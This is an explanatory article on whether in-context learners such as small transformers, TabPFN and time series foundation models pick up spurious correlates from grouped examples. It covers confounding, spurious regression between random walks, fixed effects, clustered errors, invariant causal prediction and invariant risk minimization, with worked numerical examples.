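# Do in-context learners rely on spurious correlates when related examples share structure?

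## What is an in-context learner, and what are grouped examples?

In-context learning is a trained model's ability to pick up a new task from examples in its input, with no change to its weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The labelled examples are called the context, and the new case the model has to label is called the query. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with GPT-3, an early large language model. Given the French words *maison* and *chat* with their English translations, then *chien* alone, the model continues with "dog".

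Examples often come in groups, or sets with a shared source. Many papers call a group an "environment". Patients of one hospital share its equipment and admission rules, and many economic series respond to the same recession. Within a group, features can be correlated for reasons that do not hold elsewhere, and a learner that has only those examples may treat the correlation as a general rule.

### From context to prediction

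In-context learning needs two phases. In the first, pretraining, developers adjust a network's weights over a very large number of tasks. Garg and colleagues pretrained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. An operation called attention lets each element of a transformer's input draw on the others. For every training sequence, they picked a random linear function of 20 variables, generated random inputs, computed the outputs, and had the network predict each output from the input-output pairs before it. They stopped changing the weights after 500,000 training steps.

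In the second phase, a user gives the network the context and the query together. The network returns a prediction after one forward pass, a single run from input to output. A different context produces a different prediction rule because it changes the intermediate values the network computes during that pass. The weights do not change, and nothing carries over to the next input.

Garg and colleagues trained a transformer on about 32 million linear functions. Even the best match among them would give an error of around 0.2 on a new function. With 40 examples in its context, the transformer's error was below 0.001, so recall of functions from training does not explain the result.

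Four kinds of in-context learner are relevant to the question of spurious correlates. One is the small transformer trained from scratch on synthetic tasks. Researchers can control all of its training data, but it is very different from any model in daily use.

Tabular foundation models take a whole table of labelled rows as context and predict the labels of further rows. The best known is TabPFN. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, presented its second version, which handled about 10,000 rows. According to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a technical report from the developer, Prior Labs, the current version handles a million rows and ranks first on TabArena, a standard benchmark for tabular prediction.

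Time series foundation models forecast series they weren't trained on, using each series' own past as context, sometimes together with covariates (additional series that may help). One such model, Amazon's Chronos-2, uses "group attention" to pass information between related series. Tabular models can also forecast. On a forecasting benchmark, the general TabPFN-3.5 beats an earlier TabPFN version specialised for forecasting. Large language models take their examples as text. They learn to use these examples by training on general text rather than on explicit learning tasks, so their pretraining distribution is much harder to describe.

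### What the models are thought to compute

In simple linear settings the answer is close to textbook regression. Least squares looks for the coefficients w that minimise the sum of squared differences between the observed outputs y and the predictions w·x. Ridge regression adds a penalty, λ times the squared length of w, which pulls the coefficients towards zero and steadies them when data are few or noisy. Its solution is

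w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where X holds the inputs, one row per example, and I is the identity matrix. Setting λ to zero gives least squares.

With 20 noiseless examples in 20 dimensions, least squares recovers the function exactly. Garg and colleagues' transformer had an error of 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) directly compared a transformer's predictions with those of other learning methods. On noiseless problems in eight dimensions, their 16-layer transformer agreed with least squares to within a normalised squared difference of 0.01 for almost any number of examples, and agreed much less with nearest-neighbour methods. When they added noise, it most closely matched ridge regression with a penalty that grew with the noise. Networks of two to four layers behaved most like ridge regression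 even without noise, and a one-layer network most resembled a single step of gradient descent, though not very closely.

The penalty that fitted best was λ = σ²/τ², the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the true coefficients across tasks. This is the value that Bayesian statistics prescribes, and it leads to the more general account. A Bayesian predictor starts from a prior, a probability distribution over possible tasks. The context makes some tasks more probable and others less, which gives the posterior distribution. The prediction is an average over all tasks, each weighted by its posterior probability:

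p(y | x, context) = ∫ p(y | x, task) p(task | context) d(task).

Pretraining drives a network towards this rule because no other rule has a lower average error over the pretraining tasks. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, split the expected squared error into the "Bayes gap", which is the distance between the trained network and the ideal Bayesian predictor, and the uncertainty about the task that remains after the context, which no network can remove. Researchers call the network's inference "amortized" because the network learns the computationally demanding inference rule once, in pretraining, and then reuses it (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

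*Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) distinguishes the algorithmic view from the Bayesian one and draws on both. The two views can agree. For example, with normally distributed coefficients and noise, the Bayesian prediction is the same as ridge regression's. A real network may still fall short of the Bayesian ideal, as the shallow ones did, so *Learning Source Structure* (2026) treats the Bayesian predictor as a reference to test networks against. Most importantly, this ideal depends on the pretraining tasks. If a correlation in the context always holds for the query as well, pretraining never penalises a network for relying on it.

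*TabPFN* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the second version of the TabPFN model was trained. The developers generated about 130 million synthetic tables, each from a randomly chosen structural causal model. Such a model is a graph with arrows from causes to effects, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes plus random noise. The generator fills in the variables without causes first, works through the graph in causal order, and then picks some variables as features and one as the target. The rows of each table are independent draws from the same causal model. The developers split each table into a mock training set and a mock test set, gave the network the training set as context, and adjusted its weights to raise the probability it assigned to the true labels in the test set.

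The network learns to predict the target without being told which features cause it, even though the tables come from causal models. A feature may instead be an effect of the target or share a cause with it. Using such a feature improves the network's predictions as long as the test rows come from the same causal model as the context.

Later versions of TabPFN trained on more varied data. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), the third version still trained on synthetic data alone, but some tables had a time order, and in some tasks the test rows fell outside the range of the training rows. For TabPFN-3.5, the developers also adjusted the data generator towards grouped data, with the test rows in a different group from the training rows.

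### A hospital with a misleading machine

Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026), in *Entangled by Design*, give an example that fixes the remaining terms. A hospital wants to predict patients' recovery, Y. Its measurements contain the patient's true state of health, C, and also an offset, S, that comes from the hospital's equipment. Demographics, U, which nobody recorded, affect which ward a patient enters, and with it the conditions of measurement. They also affect how the patient responds to treatment. In a simplified form of their model,

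S = aU + noise + m and Y = C + bU + noise,

where m is the hospital's own calibration, and a and b set how strongly demographics act on the offset and on recovery.

The link between C and Y is a stable relation, meaning it is the same across hospitals, because health causes recovery. The offset S is a spurious correlate, a feature that predicts the outcome in the context without causing it. Demographics are the confounder, a common cause of the feature and the outcome that makes the two correlate. An intervention sets a variable from outside without altering the rest of the system. For example, a technician who recalibrates the machine changes S without affecting anyone's recovery, because S does not appear in the equation for Y.

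Suppose a and b are both 0.6, U has a variance of one, and S has a variance of one within the hospital. The covariance of S and Y is then a × b = 0.36, and least squares gives S the same coefficient. Using S improves predictions for the hospital's next patients because it carries some information about demographics, which are missing from the table. If we use the model at a hospital whose machine reads two units higher, every prediction rises by 0.72, although the patients' prospects are unchanged. And if the new hospital assigns patients to wards by a different rule, S may carry no information about recovery at all.

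Such a move is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data someone uses it on. Garg and colleagues point out that in-context learners can face a shift either between the pretraining tasks and the context or between the context and the query. The hospital example is the second type. Some shifts don't involve a spurious correlate. *From Training to Deployment* (2026) describes a readmission model with 88% accuracy at its own hospital and 62% at a partner's, and distinguishes differences in equipment from differences in the mix of patients. A new mix changes how often each state of health occurs, which can reduce accuracy even when a model relies on health alone.

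### What grouping does to the usual assumption

Most theory of in-context learning assumes that the examples are independent draws from one task and that the query is one more draw from it. *When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data* (2026) formalizes this by picking a distribution, drawing all context rows from it independently, and drawing the query from the same distribution. Under this assumption, the order of the examples carries no information. Wakayama and Suzuki note that when examples depend on one another, the best prediction can depend on their order.

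Grouping breaks the assumption in two ways. The query may come from a hospital that is absent from the context, and rows from the same hospital resemble each other more than independent rows would, because they share the offset m. Let v be the variance of m between hospitals, and take the average of S over n patients. If each patient came from a different, randomly chosen hospital, the variance of that average would be (1 + v)/n, which approaches zero as n grows. If all the patients come from one hospital, the variance is v + 1/n, which stays above v however large n is. Adding patients from that hospital gives more information about it, but together they still provide only one observation of how hospitals differ.

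Whether this is harmful depends on how the model is used. A hospital that predicts for its own future patients may satisfy the assumption well enough with its own records, but a company that sells the same predictor to other hospitals does not. *Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark study of 142 datasets, therefore chooses how to test a model based on its application. A "grouped split" puts all rows of a group in either the training set or the test set, so the model is tested only on hospitals or countries missing from the training data.

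There is direct evidence that tabular models do not correctly account for dependent rows. In *When Repeated Measurements Hurt Tabular Foundation Models*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured the outcome repeatedly at each of a fixed set of inputs. More measurements should reduce error, or at least not increase it. On a simple quadratic function, four measurements per input reduced the error of all six models tested. With 256 measurements per input, three of the six, including TabPFN-3 and TabPFN-3.5, had errors 3.2 to 5.3 times as large as with one. On the same data, the error of a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method, fell to 2% of its starting value.

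The Bayesian account explains part of this. For a candidate task, let A be the probability of the observed inputs and B the probability of the outcomes given those inputs. With r readings per input, the correct posterior is proportional to prior × A × B, because the inputs were chosen only once. A predictor that treats every row as a fresh draw uses prior × Aʳ × B, so it counts the same inputs r times as evidence about the task. This experiment is a milder case than the hospital because its measurement errors were independent, while the hospital's rows share an unrecorded offset.

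Benchmarks on real data show a similar pattern. In *Beyond IID*, only two dataset properties, having more than 100,000 training rows and having a grouped split, significantly predicted a worse rank for the best tabular foundation model. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5, whose pretraining included grouped tables, matches the strongest conventional method on grouped datasets with fewer than 100,000 training rows, but that tuned neural networks still lead on grouped data overall. These rankings measure accuracy on unseen groups, so they don't show whether a model does badly because it relies on a spurious correlate or for some other reason.

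### Three questions to keep apart

Even the best learner can tell the stable relation from the spurious one only if the context contains the information needed to do so. As Vlontzos and colleagues argue, records from a single hospital do not separate C from S, because both predict recovery there and nothing in the table marks either as the cause. Records from several hospitals can help. In the simplified model, the average of S differs between hospitals but average recovery does not, which is a clue that S has no effect of its own.

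A given model may not use that clue. Even if a table has a column that names the hospital, a network may treat the rows as one pool, particularly if its pretraining tables had no groups. To find out whether it does, researchers have to experiment on the model, for instance by changing S while holding C fixed and checking whether the prediction changes.

How much a model's predictions suffer when the correlation changes depends on the new setting as well as on the model. With the coefficient of 0.36, a machine that reads two units higher shifts every prediction by 0.72, and one that reads a tenth of a unit higher shifts it by 0.036. A model that relies on a spurious correlate can therefore pass every test for years, as long as its users keep buying the same machine.

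## When do things move together without one causing the other?

In the hospital example, the equipment offset and recovery move together because demographics affect both. Two unrelated time series can also correlate because both wander or trend, and pooling groups with different averages can produce a slope that no single group has. These situations need different remedies, and each remedy requires information that an in-context learner may not receive.

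### A common cause

The coefficient of 0.36 on the equipment offset reflects a real association in the hospital's data. The estimate gets closer to 0.36 as records accumulate, and significance tests correctly indicate that the coefficient differs from zero. However, it should not be interpreted as an effect of the offset.

The remedy is to measure the common cause. If demographics were a column in the table, least squares would attribute the whole link to them and give the offset a coefficient of zero, because the rest of the offset is only calibration and noise. An unrecorded common cause still biases the estimate, however many rows the table has. An experiment that sets the offset at random avoids this bias.

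In economics, the common cause is often a movement that runs through many series at once. A factor model writes series i at time t as

xᵢₜ = λᵢFₜ + eᵢₜ,

where F is a factor such as the business cycle, λᵢ is the strength of the series' response to it, and eᵢₜ belongs to that series alone. The term λᵢFₜ is the common component, the part of the movement that all the series share. Take two series with λ = 1, and let F and both individual parts have a variance of one. The series have a correlation of 0.5, although neither affects the other.

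A large set of series has an advantage over the hospital's table because a learner can estimate the confounder, F, from the series themselves. The average of 25 such series is F plus an individual part with a variance of only 1/25. Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, note that the factor has to be strong enough for this to work, and the individual parts must not depend too much on one another.

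### Independent series that wander or trend

A random walk is a series in which each value equals the previous value plus a random step. It has no level to return to, so it tends to spend long stretches above or below its starting point. Two independent random walks often show a strong correlation because each had one or two large swings. If both walks were generated again, the correlation could just as well have the opposite sign.

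*Spurious Regression* (Ventosa-Santaulària, 2009) recounts how the statistician Udny Yule used shuffled playing cards in 1926 to show that two series can move together without one causing the other. Correlations between series of independent random numbers stayed close to zero, but correlations between running sums of such numbers were often close to one.

Econometricians call a regression spurious when it indicates a strong link between unrelated series because both wander or trend. Machine learning papers also use "spurious regression" for a problem that can occur without wandering or trending series. *Shortcut to Nowhere* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines "deep spurious regression" as predicting a continuous quantity from data in which a shortcut feature is correlated with it. In one of the paper's datasets, the task is to predict temperature from photographs of the sky, and the shortcut,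 a spurious correlate, is which of 47 webcams took the picture.

Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, measured how often the econometric problem occurs. They had noticed published equations that fitted extremely well but had strongly related errors from one period to the next. Three statistics matter here. R² is the share of the outcome's variation that the regression accounts for. The t statistic is the estimated slope divided by its standard error, which estimates how much the slope would vary between samples; a value beyond about ±2 counts as significant at the 5% level. The Durbin–Watson statistic compares each residual eₜ, the part of the outcome that the regression misses, with the residual before it:

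d = Σ(eₜ − eₜ₋₁)² / Σeₜ².

It is close to 2 when successive residuals are unrelated and close to 0 when each is nearly the same as the last.

Granger and Newbold generated two independent random walks of length 50, regressed one on the other, and repeated this 100 times. A test at the 5% level should wrongly detect a link in about five of the 100 runs, but it detected one in about 75. The t statistic averaged 4.5 in absolute value, while theory for independent observations predicts 0.8. They estimated that keeping false findings at 5% would require a t value of 11.2 instead of 2.

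They then used up to five explanatory series, all independent of the outcome, and ran each regression both on the levels and on the changes from one period to the next. Each case again had 100 runs of length 50.

| Unrelated explanatory series | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False findings, levels | 76% | 78% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| Average corrected R², levels | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
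| Average Durbin–Watson, levels | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| False findings, changes | 8% | 4% | 2% | 10% | 6% |

With five candidate explanatory variables, the regression on levels explained more than half of the variation on average, entirely by coincidence. Granger and Newbold concluded that an equation is misspecified if its residuals are strongly correlated over time, whatever its R².

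Steady trends can also make independent series appear related, even without a random walk. In *On spurious regressions with trending variables*, Wu, You and Zou (2016) simulated pairs of independent series that each rose by 0.2 per period, with noise around the trend. When the series were 50 periods long, the standard test detected a link in 98% to 100% of 10,000 runs. They treat the trend as a lurking variable, which both series follow but the regression omits. When they added time to the regression and, where needed, corrected for correlation between successive errors, false findings fell to between 4% and 7%.

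The correction matters because unrelated series can appear related even when neither has a trend or is a random walk. For two trendless series in which each value kept 90% of the previous value's deviation from the mean, the uncorrected test found a false relationship 44% of the time. When only one series had this persistence, the rate was the usual 5%.

### Why longer series make it worse

When observations are independent, researchers can eventually identify a chance correlation by enlarging the sample. Phillips proved in *Understanding Spurious Regressions in Econometrics* (1985; published in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 1986) that this does not work for independent random walks. Ventosa-Santaulària gives a simplified derivation based on counting powers of the series length T.

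After t steps of variance one, a random walk has a variance of t. Over a walk of T steps, its squared values are therefore of order T, and their sum is of order T². The sum of the products of the two walks is also of order T², with a sign that depends on their paths. The regression slope is the ratio of these sums, so its size neither shrinks nor grows with T. It converges to a random quantity that varies from one pair of walks to another, rather than to its true value of zero.

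The residuals wander too, so their variance is of order T. The usual standard error is the square root of the ratio of that variance to the sum of squares of the explanatory series. That sum is of order T², so the standard error shrinks like √(T/T²) = 1/√T. The slope does not shrink, so the t statistic grows like √T. For independent observations, the slope also shrinks like 1/√T, so the t statistic does not grow.

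R² is a ratio of two sums of order T², so it stays random however long the series are. The numerator of the Durbin–Watson statistic adds up the squares of T changes whose typical size doesn't grow with T, so it is of order T. The denominator is of order T², so the statistic falls toward zero as T grows. This explains why the equations that worried Granger and Newbold combined a high R² with a low Durbin–Watson value.

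In simulations by Ventosa-Santaulària, the share of false findings grew from 68% at length 50 to 76% at 100, 83% at 200 and 90% at 500. Granger and Newbold found 76% at length 50, but from only 100 runs, so the difference from 68% could be chance. A common type of standard error that allows for correlation between neighbouring errors lowered the rates only to between 57% and 77%.

Flexible methods are no better at avoiding false links between independent random walks. Distance correlation equals zero only if two variables are fully independent, so it detects curved relations as well as straight ones. Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, computed it for 2,000 pairs of independent walks at each of several lengths. Its average was 0.51 at length 50 and 0.50 at length 5,000. For the individual steps of the same walks, it fell from 0.24 to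 0.025 over the same lengths. Zhu and Xie also proved that the usual permutation test fails. The test shuffles one of the series many times and checks whether the original correlation stands out from the shuffled ones. It almost always does, because shuffling destroys the wandering as well as any link between the series, and for long enough series a false positive is almost certain.

Phillips later questioned whether such regressions should be called "spurious". As Ventosa-Santaulària reports, Phillips argued in 1998 that one random walk can validly describe another over a given stretch, much as a curve can be built up from other curves. This argument concerns the stretch already observed, but a forecaster needs the relation to continue, and there is no reason to expect that when the walks are independent.

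### Differencing and cointegration

The simplest remedy is differencing, which replaces each value with its change since the previous period. The change in a random walk is the latest random step, so two independent walks become two sets of independent observations and the ordinary tests work again. In Granger and Newbold's table, differencing reduced the rate of false findings from 76–96% to 2–10%.

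*Regression with Stationary Time Series*, a chapter of Reed College course notes, gives a real example. Regressing attendance at American League baseball games on US income per person over 47 years gives an R² of 0.939 and a t statistic of about 26. In yearly changes, R² is 0.005 and the slope is not significant. Differencing removed the false certainty but also most of the information, so income may still affect attendance. The slope in changes is 766 with a standard error of 1,599, and its 95% interval, roughly −2,400 to 3,900, includes the original slope of 3,323.

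Granger and Newbold warned against treating differencing as a universal solution and suggested building models with both levels and changes. Differencing doesn't always remove even coincidental correlations. Ventosa-Santaulària describes results in which spurious findings persist after differencing for "long memory" series, whose dependence on the past fades very slowly. Differencing also doesn't remove the effect of a common cause, because a recession that drives two series drives their changes too.

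Its main drawback is that it discards the relation between the levels, which is real for some wandering series. The Nobel Prize's *Statistical Methods for Economic Time Series*, an explainer for the 2003 economics prize that Granger shared with Robert Engle, gives the example of the exchange rate between yen and dollar and the ratio of Japanese to US prices. Each wanders, but economic theory predicts that they cannot drift apart indefinitely, because goods would then become much cheaper in one country than in the other. Series are cointegrated if each wanders but some combination of them, such as y − βx, keeps returning to a fixed level.

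An error-correction model uses this combination directly:

Δyₜ = −α(yₜ₋₁ − βxₜ₋₁) + γΔxₜ + noise,

where Δ stands for the change since the previous period, α is the speed of adjustment, and the fixed level is zero. With α = 0.2, a gap of 10 between y and its long-run value lowers the next change in y by 2. A regression on changes alone has no term for the gap, so it can forecast next month reasonably well and still miss where the series will eventually go. Chen and Wang point out that neural forecasters run the same risk if their preprocessing removes the levels. Given the levels, a flexible model may learn the adjustment without anyone writing the term into it.

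Regressing one series on another in levels is useless for unrelated random walks, because the slope never settles, but works well when the series are cointegrated. *Structural Analysis of Vector Autoregressive Models* (2023) explains that the estimate for cointegrated series converges at rate T, faster than the usual √T. To distinguish the cases, econometricians test whether the residuals return to a fixed level or wander. Ventosa-Santaulària cites a proof that this test can wrongly indicate cointegration when unrelated series have drifts or structural breaks.

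Cointegration rules out coincidence but does not establish causation. Let F be a random walk, and let x and y each equal F plus separate noise. Then y − x doesn't drift, and the two series stay together for as long as F drives both. Changing x from outside would not change y. F is a confounder, like the hospital's demographics.

### Differences between groups

Groups can produce a misleading slope even without time. Suppose three hospitals each report two patients, with the dose of a drug as x and the severity of symptoms as y:

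- the first hospital has (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5);
- the second has (2.5, 3.5) and (3.5, 2.5);
- the third has (4.5, 5.5) and (5.5, 4.5).

The pairs have their centres at (1, 1), (3, 3) and (5, 5). In every hospital, the patient with one more unit of the drug has symptoms one unit milder, a slope of −1. If we pool the six patients, the slope is positive, because hospitals with sicker patients prescribe more. The distances between the centres contribute 16 to the sum of squares of x and 16 to the sum of products. The differences inside the pairs contribute 1.5 and −1.5. The pooled slope is

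(16 − 1.5) / (16 + 1.5) = 0.83.

Fixed effects remove the differences between the centres. The method subtracts each group's average x and y from its values and runs the regression on what remains, which is equivalent to giving every group its own intercept. Here, three copies each of (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) remain, and the slope is −1.5/1.5 = −1. A hospital's typical severity is a common cause of dose and symptoms, but it is the same for every patient there, so the subtraction removes it even if nobody has measured it.

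Fixed effects cannot remove a common cause that varies within the group. If doctors in each hospital gave the larger dose to the patient who was already recovering, the slope within each pair would again be −1 even if the drug were useless, so fixed effects would estimate −1.

Fixed effects can even increase the bias. In the earlier example, where demographics link the equipment offset S to recovery, calibration differs between hospitals with variance v. Pooled over many hospitals, S has a variance of 1 + v and still has a covariance of 0.36 with recovery, so its coefficient is 0.36/(1 + v), or 0.09 when v = 3. Fixed effects subtract the calibration and bring the coefficient back to 0.36, when the true effect is zero. The differences between hospitals, which were misleading in the dose example, help here by shrinking the coefficient toward zero.

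Fixed effects also provide no starting level for a new group. For a patient on a dose of 7 at a fourth hospital, we can't use the slope of −1 to predict severity unless we know something about that hospital's average dose and severity. The pooled line predicts a severity of 6.3. If the hospital's average dose and severity were both 7, this would be a fairly good forecast, but the line would be badly wrong about the effect of raising the dose.

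### What a group of examples is worth

Grouping also affects how much a sample can prove, even if the slope itself is right. Let r be the within-group correlation, the correlation between two members of the same group. For groups of m members, *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the design effect, the factor by which a study has to increase its sample to make up for the grouping:

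design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r.

With 100 examples in five groups of 20 and r = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. For estimating an average, the 100 examples therefore carry as much information as 100/10.5, or about 9.5, independent ones. Larger groups hardly help, since a million examples in the same five groups would be equivalent to just under 5/0.5 = 10 independent ones. In the hospital example, r equals v/(1 + v), so r = 0.5 means that calibration varies as much between hospitals as readings do within one.

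Such a high correlation is unusual in some fields. The same education paper puts most values between 0 and 0.20. At r = 0.05, the 100 examples would be worth about 51 independent ones, which is still a large loss. For a slope, the loss also depends on how much the feature varies within groups. The full design effect applies if the feature is the same for every example in a group, but there is almost no loss if its values are no more alike within groups than between them.

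An analyst who ignores a design effect of 10.5 reports standard errors that are too small by a factor of √10.5, about 3.2. An interval meant to contain the true average 95% of the time would contain it about 45% of the time.

Clustered standard errors correct this. Each row contributes to the uncertainty of a slope through the product of its residual and its feature's distance from the mean. A formula for independent rows squares every contribution and adds the squares. The clustered formula first adds the contributions within each group and squares the totals:

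variance of slope = Σ_groups [Σ_rows in group (xᵢ − x̄)eᵢ]² / [Σ_all rows (xᵢ − x̄)²]².

If the contributions in a group tend to have the same sign, their total is large and so is the standard error. According to *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), the method allows any pattern of dependence inside a group but assumes the groups are independent of one another. Hospitals hit by the same epidemic would violate that assumption.

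Clustering also needs many groups, because each group supplies only one total. *Recent Developments in Inference* (2021) collects rules of thumb: 42 groups according to one textbook, 30 to 40 according to another author, and perhaps 20 if all groups have the same size. Five is far too few. Clustering fails badly with the three hospitals that have two patients each. The standard error of the pooled slope falls from 0.19 when computed row by row to 0.06 with clustering, which makes the estimate look more certain. This happens because the two contributions from each of the outer hospitals nearly cancel.

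Even with enough groups, clustering changes only the standard error. The pooled slope stays at 0.83, so a clustered analysis of a thousand such hospitals would show, with high statistical confidence, that higher doses go with worse symptoms.

### What a learner has to see

Differencing, error correction and the Durbin–Watson check all compare neighbouring observations, so they require time order. A learner that treats its context as an unordered set therefore cannot apply them to two random walks unless a column gives the date. The least-squares slope, its ordinary standard error and R² do not depend on the order of the rows.

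Fixed effects and clustered standard errors require group labels, which are easy to lose. *Fitness-Related Short Video Engagement and Body Appreciation*, a 2026 survey of 536 people in 12 sections, kept no record of who belonged to which section. Its analysts could only calculate that the sample would be equivalent to about 373 independent people if the within-group correlation were 0.01, or about 100 if it were 0.10. They could not determine which figure applied. An in-context learner whose table lacks a hospital column has the same problem, although it may be able to guess the groups if they are as far apart as the three pairs above.

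An unrecorded common cause that varies within groups is harder to account for, because neither the order of the examples nor their group labels identify it. A learner needs the missing variable itself, a good substitute such as an estimated common component, or data from an experiment.

Many real contexts contain several groups, each followed over time, so a learner has to combine the remedies. Ventosa-Santaulària reports that regressions between independent wandering series remain spurious in such panels even with fixed effects, because subtracting a hospital's average leaves its series still wandering, only now around zero. Differencing removes the wandering, but only if the learner knows both the order of the readings and which hospital each came from. Without hospital labels, it would subtract the last reading of one hospital from the first reading of the next.

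## Can grouped examples reveal which relation is stable?

Records from several hospitals can show that one relation stays the same while another changes. Whether a learner should ignore the changing relation depends on where its queries come from. If a new patient comes from a hospital already in the context, a spurious correlate usually improves the prediction.

### Why the best predictor uses a spurious correlate

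Suppose several sites want to predict recovery, Y, from a patient's health on admission, X₁, and from the patient's own rating of the recovery on a questionnaire, X₂. Health affects recovery, and recovery affects the rating:

Y = X₁ + noise of variance 1 and X₂ = Y + noise of variance v.

All variables have a mean of zero, and X₁ has a variance of one. The first site uses a detailed questionnaire with v = 1, and the second uses a crude one with v = 4. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar example, but there the noise in Y changes between sites. The rating is a spurious correlate because it predicts recovery without causing it. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) uses the term more narrowly, avoiding it for features that the outcome causes.

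Predicting Y from X₁ leaves an error of variance 1, and reading Y off X₂ leaves an error of variance v. The best prediction weights each by the inverse of its error variance:

prediction = (vX₁ + X₂) / (v + 1), with an expected squared error of v / (v + 1).

The weights on (X₁, X₂) are therefore (0.5, 0.5) at the first site and (0.8, 0.2) at the second. Predicting from X₁ alone gives a slope of 1 and an error of 1 at both sites. Adding the rating, X₂, cuts the error to 0.5 at the first site and 0.8 at the second.

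At a third site, the questionnaire's scale is reversed, so X₂ = −Y + noise of variance 1. The first site's weights then give an error of X₁ plus 1.5 times the noise in Y minus 0.5 times the noise in X₂. Its variance is 1 + 2.25 + 0.25 = 3.5, more than three times the error variance when predicting from X₁ alone.

This risk doesn't always justify dropping X₂. If a share p of the queries come from the third site and the rest from the first, the first site's weights give an average error of 0.5 + 3p, which is below 1 when p is less than 1/6. Even at p = 1/6, the best linear rule still uses X₂, with weights of about (0.83, 0.26). The weight on X₂ reaches zero only when half the queries come from the reversed site. Pretraining with occasional reversals would teach a network to rely less on such a feature without ignoring it.

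Rosenfeld and colleagues distinguish two ideal predictors. The Bayes classifier uses every informative feature and has the lowest error on the distribution it was built for. The optimal invariant predictor uses only features whose relation to the outcome is the same in all groups, which gives it the lowest worst-case error when the other relations can change arbitrarily.

"What if" questions require something else again. Pretraining on observational data, which record what happened without an experiment, leads a network towards p(y | x), the distribution of the outcome among cases where the feature happened to equal x. The result of setting the feature to x from outside is p(y | do(x)). With one common cause u, such as the unrecorded demographics in the example of the equipment offset,

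p(y | x) = Σᵤ p(y | x, u) p(u | x) and p(y | do(x)) = Σᵤ p(y | x, u) p(u).

Only the last factor differs, because recalibrating the machine doesn't change anyone's demographics. A Bayes-optimal predictor trained on observational data therefore predicts the effect of an intervention from an association, here 0.36 per unit of offset when the true effect is zero. A predictor avoids this error if it conditions on variables that block the confounding, since p(y | x, u) is the same in both formulas. Otherwise the records may not be enough to determine the effect, because causal models with different effects can generate identical observational data.

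### Invariant causal prediction

Groups supply some of the missing information. Given all the direct causes of an outcome, the distribution of the outcome does not change when someone intervenes on other variables. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use this property in reverse, to search for the causes:

1. For each subset of the features, regress the outcome on that subset and test whether the coefficients and the size of the residuals are the same in every group.
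2. Keep the subsets that pass.
3. Return the features that appear in all of them.

One version of the test fits the regression on all groups but one and checks whether its errors on the remaining group are larger than expected by chance.

At the first two sites, the method rejects X₂ alone and X₁ with X₂, because their coefficients differ. X₁ alone passes. However, the empty set passes too, since recovery has the same mean and variance at both sites. The only features common to all the surviving sets are then none at all, and the method returns nothing. It needs a change in X₁ as well. Suppose patients at the second site vary more on admission, so that X₁ has a variance of 3 there:

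| Features used | First site | Second site | Same at both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | variance of Y is 2 | variance of Y is 4 | No |
| X₁ | slope 1, residual variance 1 | slope 1, residual variance 1 | Yes |
| X₂ | slope 0.67 | slope 0.50 | No |
| X₁ and X₂ | weights 0.5 and 0.5 | weights 0.8 and 0.2 | No |

Now only one set survives, and the method correctly returns X₁.

With tests at the 5% level, there is at least a 95% chance that every feature the method returns is a direct cause. The method returns only the features common to all sets that pass. The true set of causes passes its test with at least 95% probability, and when it does, it must contain every returned feature. If all the data come from one group, the empty set passes and the method again returns nothing.

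The test can also reject the equipment offset. A machine that reads higher raises the predictions of a shared regression but not the recoveries. The mean residual therefore differs between hospitals, and every set that contains the offset fails the test. Fixed effects would remove this difference, because they give the offset the same coefficient at every hospital.

The guarantee assumes that nothing intervenes on the outcome itself or on a hidden confounder. The groups need not correspond to known experiments. An analyst may create them by splitting one dataset, as long as the outcome does not affect the splitting variable. Splitting patients by their questionnaire ratings would break this rule, because patients with high ratings tend to have recovered better than their health on admission predicted. Computation is another limit, since 30 features already have more than a billion subsets.

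### Invariant risk minimization

Testing subsets makes sense for columns in a table, but not for the pixels of an image, none of which is a cause by itself. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore have a network learn its own features. Invariant risk minimization looks for a representation of the input such that the best final predictor on top of it is the same in all groups. Among such representations, it prefers the one with the lowest error. The practical version minimises

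Σₑ [Rₑ(f) + λ (slope of Rₑ(w·f) in w, at w = 1)²],

where f is the predictor, Rₑ is its average error in group e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The factor w multiplies all of the predictor's outputs. If f already has the right scale for a group, changing w slightly does not reduce the error there, and the penalty for that group is zero.

When X₁ varies equally at the first two sites, ordinary training on the pooled records gives weights of about (0.71, 0.29). Multiplying the resulting predictions by 1.11 would reduce the error at the first site, and the best multiplier at the second is 0.91, so the penalty is positive at both. For predictions from X₁ alone, the best multiplier is 1 at every site.

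In fact, no linear rule that uses X₂ escapes the penalty. For weights (a, b), the penalty at a site is zero when

a + 2b = a² + 2ab + b²(2 + v).

Subtracting the condition for v = 1 from the condition for v = 4 leaves 0 = 3b², so b must be zero. Then a is either 1 or 0, and a = 1 gives the lower error. Invariant causal prediction selected no features on the same data because it could not rule out that none of them causes recovery. Invariant risk minimization only has to choose a predictor, so it can choose X₁.

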